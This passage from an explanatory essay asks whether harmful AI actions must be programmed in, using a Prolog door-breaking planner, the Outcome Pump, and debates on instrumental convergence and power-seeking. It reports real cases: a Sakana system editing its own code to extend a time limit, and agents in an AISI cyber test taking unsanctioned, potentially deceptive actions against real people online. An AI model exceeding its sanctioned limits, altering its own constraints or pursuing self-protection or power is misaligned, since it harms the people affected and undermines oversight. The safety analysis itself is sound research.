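step(break_door, s(hall,Key,locked),  s(hall,Key,open)).
step(enter,      s(hall,Key,open),    s(study,Key,open)).

plan(S,S,[]).
plan(S,G,[A|As]) :- step(A,S,T), plan(T,G,As).
```

The two clauses for `plan` work like the ones for `path`, with situations in place of rooms and actions in place of doors. To get the shortest plan first, we ask:

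```
?- length(P,_), plan(s(hall,no_key,locked), s(study,_,_), P).
```

Here `length(P,_)` makes Prolog try plans with no steps, then one step, then two, and so on. No plan with fewer than two steps reaches the study. At two steps Prolog finds `[break_door,enter]` and prints it. The plan to fetch the key, unlock the door and enter has three steps, so Prolog prints it only if the user asks for another answer.

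Now suppose that breaking the door has a cost of 10 and every other step has a cost of 1, and that we search for the cheapest plan. Breaking and entering costs 11, the plan with the key costs 3, and the robot leaves the door intact. Here are the first plans that different versions produce:

| Search | Change to the clauses | First plan |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | None | Break the door, enter |
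| Prolog's usual order | None | Fetch the key, unlock, enter |
| Prolog's usual order | `break_door` moved to the top | Break the door, fetch the key, enter |
| Cheapest first | None | Fetch the key, unlock, enter |
| Cheapest first | `fetch_key` removed | Break the door, enter |
| Any of these | `break_door` removed | Fetch the key, unlock, enter |

The third plan is silly, since the robot breaks the door and then fetches a key it no longer needs. It fetches the key because `fetch_key` is the first clause that fits once the door is open.

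The last line of the table supports the critics. A search can find a plan that breaks the door only if someone has written a clause for that harmful action, no matter how fast the computer is or how much shorter the plan would be.

In the robot example, the clause for breaking the door is as short and simple as the one for unlocking it, so making the harmful action possible took no more work. The search assembled the plan for breaking in from clauses that a programmer might have included for use in a fire, although nobody wrote that plan or told the robot to damage anything.

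The program also has no representation of damage. It records the door as `open` after either `unlock` or `break_door`, so the two resulting states differ only in whether the robot has the key. A commenter in the 2012 LessWrong thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* made a similar point in reply to the claim that an AI would drive a patient to suicide only if its programmers had specifically written that behaviour. The commenter said that a system treats suicide as irrelevant unless somebody programs it to take suicide into account.

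With a cost of 10 for breaking the door, the robot avoids doing so only if another plan has a lower total cost. If the key were ten steps away instead of one, fetching and using it would cost 12, so the robot would break the door. If someone has taken the key, breaking the door is the only plan left, and the robot will follow it even if we raise its cost to a million. To rule the plan out, we have to remove the clause or add a constraint like Kowalski's rule against stealing.

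### When nobody writes the harmful clause

Removing a clause works because this planner has a separate clause for everything it can do. Suppose we give the robot a more general description of pushing. Each kind of door resists with a certain force, and any stronger push opens it:

```
resists(shut,10).
resists(locked,900).

step(push(Force), s(hall,Key,Door), s(hall,Key,open)) :-
    resists(Door,R), member(Force,[50,1000]), Force > R.
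```

We delete `break_door` and change `unlock` so that it leaves the door shut but not locked. The shortest plan is now `[push(1000),enter]`. The program contains no clause about breaking anything, but the robot would still force the lock. The gentler plan takes four steps: fetching the key, unlocking the door, pushing with a force of 50 and entering.

We could remove 1000 from the list of forces, but the programmer may have included it so that the robot could move a wardrobe. Once a system's actions are general enough, the same clauses enable both harmful and useful actions, so it becomes hard to remove the harmful ones without losing some of the useful ones.

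The people in the 2012 thread came close to agreeing about this. They were discussing whether a predictive AI would learn to make its predictions come true by announcing them. One thought programmers would have to build in this behaviour deliberately. Another replied that a general-purpose predictor might take its own announcements into account by default, since they are part of the world and it would have plenty of data about them. The first accepted that the answer depended on the algorithm.

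The charge about abstraction holds for only some programs. It holds for a spam filter, which can produce only two outputs. A language model agent that can type commands or write messages is more like the robot with the general push, because nobody lists in advance what it can write.

Another commenter in the thread went much further and claimed that "Most math kills you" and that safe mathematics is rare and hard to find. In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky similarly wrote that the vast majority of goals that seem plausible at first glance would kill us if a powerful system reliably pursued them. Neither gave a way of counting the kinds of mathematics or the goals. The locked-door planner is safe mathematics, but only because it is so weak, and both writers had far more powerful systems in mind.

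### Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky thinks the common mistake is to consider too few harmful actions. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a device called the Outcome Pump. The user specifies an outcome, and the device resets time until that outcome occurs.

In Yudkowsky's example, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building with his mother trapped inside. The device can't understand English, so he shows it a photograph of her and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. A human rescuer would never have thought of blowing up the building. Yudkowsky says the request sounds safe because people don't consider plans they regard as terrible.

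He also gives a biological example. Some early biologists thought that if natural selection favoured small populations, animals would evolve to have fewer young. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, the animals evolved cannibalism, especially of young females. Nobody had designed a mechanism for cannibalism, and the biologists had considered only solutions they would have used themselves.

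The example of the burning building can't settle the dispute, though, because the Outcome Pump doesn't need a model or a search. It resets time until something suitable happens, so every physically possible future is available to it. The critics ask how a program would come to have that same range.

Even the Outcome Pump doesn't make all futures equally available. If it resets 99% of the futures in which a coin lands heads and 1% of those in which it lands tails, a fair coin becomes 99 times as likely to land tails as heads. In general, the device multiplies the original odds by the ratio of the two chances of not being reset. Suppose a rescue would normally be 10,000 times as likely as an explosion. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if its chance of not being reset is more than 10,000 times as high. If the user gave distance a smaller bonus, the result would probably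 be a rescue by a firefighter.

In a note he added in 2024, Yudkowsky says the example isn't about AI. He meant it to show how much information it would take to specify what people value, because a wish covers only a small part of it. As Loosemore's critics argued, an AI could understand the rest without caring about it. The example only partly answers the charge about abstraction, because it explains why a harmful plan can satisfy a request but not whether any particular system would find one.

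### Kruel on chess computers and drives

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would develop certain "drives", such as protecting itself, acquiring resources, improving itself and keeping its goals unchanged. Alexander Kruel, the critic who argued with Rob Bensinger in 2013, thought each of these drives was extra complexity that somebody would have to build.

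Kruel's main comparison was with chess computers. Programmers can specify winning as a chess computer's goal because chess defines it precisely, but protecting oneself and acquiring resources in the open world have no similar definition. A chess computer doesn't try to stop anyone unplugging it, and programming it to do so would be much harder than programming it to play well. Kruel thought it strange to expect that programmers would fail to specify what they wanted from an AI and yet get these far vaguer drives right by accident. He compared such an AI to a self-driving car that never damages itself in a crash but somehow runs over as many people as possible.

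Bensinger replied that people can win at chess although evolution didn't design them for it, so a general intelligence needn't have each ability built in separately. He also thought that more resources would help with all but a few of the goals that require great intelligence. And he warned Kruel that even if a superintelligence would be hard to build, it wouldn't follow that it would be safe once built.

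The best-known version of the argument Kruel was attacking is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that some things, including survival and resources, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. On this account, nobody has to build in a drive for these things, because it follows from the agent's goal and its knowledge of how the world works.

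The planner does something similar on a tiny scale. If the key on the hook opens nine of the ten rooms off the hall and we delete `break_door`, the plan for reaching any of those nine rooms will begin with `fetch_key`. The program has no clause for wanting keys, and fetching one is useful only because of the steps that follow.

This supports Bostrom against Kruel, but Kruel isn't entirely wrong. The planner fetches the key only because a clause describes what keys do. No clause describes the robot's power switch, so the planner would never produce a plan to protect it, even if someone was about to turn the robot off. A chess computer has the same limitation, since its model of the game doesn't include its plug. The extra complexity that Kruel demanded belongs in the model of the world, and a system with a good enough model doesn't need a separate drive.

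Language models learn such a model from text, which includes a lot about keys, power switches and what people do with them. In 2013 it was natural to assume that programmers would have to write the model themselves. Developers would now have to make an effort to keep this knowledge out.

### Doubts about instrumental convergence

Fetching a key is still a long way from taking over the world. Our planner fetches one key and stops, because fetching a second would only make the plan longer. But if the robot couldn't tell which key fitted and tried to make success as likely as possible, it might collect every key it could reach, including other people's. The argument for danger depends on details like these, which are easy to miss in an abstract description.

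Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. In "What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these proofs don't establish that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. Power may be useful for most goals without an agent being likely to seek it, and an agent that seeks some power may not seek that much.

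The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis with decision theory in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024). He supposed that an agent's desires were selected at random and asked which choices it would be more likely to make. He found some biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, and give it more options later.

A building with two doors illustrates the last of these. The left door leads to one room and the right door to three, and the agent's favourite room is equally likely to be any of the four, so the agent will go right 75% of the time. But Gallow found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. His results also have limited application to real systems, because he assumed random desires, whereas developers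 try to select them. Training doesn't produce desires at random, although it doesn't always produce the ones developers intended, as CoinRun showed.

Self-improvement is also on Bostrom's list, but Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubts that capable, goal-seeking systems would naturally attempt it. He argues that an AI would face the same problem as its makers, because an improved version might have different goals and be powerful enough to impose them. An AI that couldn't solve this problem would have good reason not to improve itself. Salib accepts that AIs might reason about their interests but disagrees with Bostrom about what they would conclude.

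The closest recent argument to the charge about abstraction is in "The Adolescence of Technology", a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He argued that people who think powerful AI will inevitably seek power mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. People who don't build AI systems, he wrote, underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong. This story assumes an AI with a single narrow goal, whereas his company's researchers had found models to be psychologically much more complicated, with many humanlike motives picked up from their training text.

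Kruel concluded that the danger would have to be built, but Amodei thought that such complicated systems might behave destructively for many reasons that were hard to predict. For example, an AI might pick up ideas about rebellion from science fiction. If models absorb human motives from text, they presumably absorb human misdeeds too, so harmful actions become available without anyone choosing to include them.

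### Unsanctioned actions in 2026

A minor early example of an unplanned action came in 2024, when the company Sakana AI let a language model run its own experiments. Some of them took so long that they hit a time limit. According to a passage quoted in a comment on *Near-mode thinking on AI*, the system tried to modify its own code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. Nobody had to write a clause for evading time limits, because the system had a general ability to edit code and the limit was in the code.

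The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a much more serious case in August 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents working on a cybersecurity challenge took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that were directed at real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of its 122 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
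|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI found no evidence that the actions had caused real-world harm. Most of them came from a single line of activity by one agent, so they don't amount to 19 independent incidents. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, so the results are a poor guide to how often the public versions would act similarly. It also couldn't tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

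Even so, this is good evidence against the strongest form of the charge. Nobody had programmed these actions or told the agents to take them. The agents had access to a computer and the internet, and found the actions while trying to complete the task. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called the longest sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

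The figures don't show that the agents chose harmful actions as readily as harmless ones. In 112 runs, the agents took no unsanctioned action that AISI could identify, although they had internet access. The models also differed widely. About one run in five with Mythos 5 included such an action, compared with one in 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If all the models could take these actions, something else must explain the difference, perhaps how capable the models were, how persistently they worked or how their developers had trained them. The counts can't separate these explanations.

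The incident gives only limited support to Bostrom's thesis. AISI concluded that the agents acted as they did to complete the task, which is instrumental behaviour of the kind he describes. But their behaviour is closer to the robot breaking the door than to an agent accumulating power for whatever goals it might have later.

In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The institute thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards solutions that go outside the task's limits, much as our robot breaks the door, whatever the penalty, once the key is gone. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

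Schneier (2026) read the instructions and thought the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. He writes in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that "They behaved like a genie." AISI confirms that it hadn't specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, and explains that it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. A human tester would have taken the restriction for granted, and in most runs the agents acted as though they had too.

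AISI has since started to build finer controls on internet access into these tests, on the principle that containment should hold even if a model tests its limits. Blocking a connection works whatever the agent's preferences, like deleting the clause for breaking the door. But like limiting the robot's strength, it can also hinder the task, because AISI had opened the connection so that the agents could download the tools they needed.
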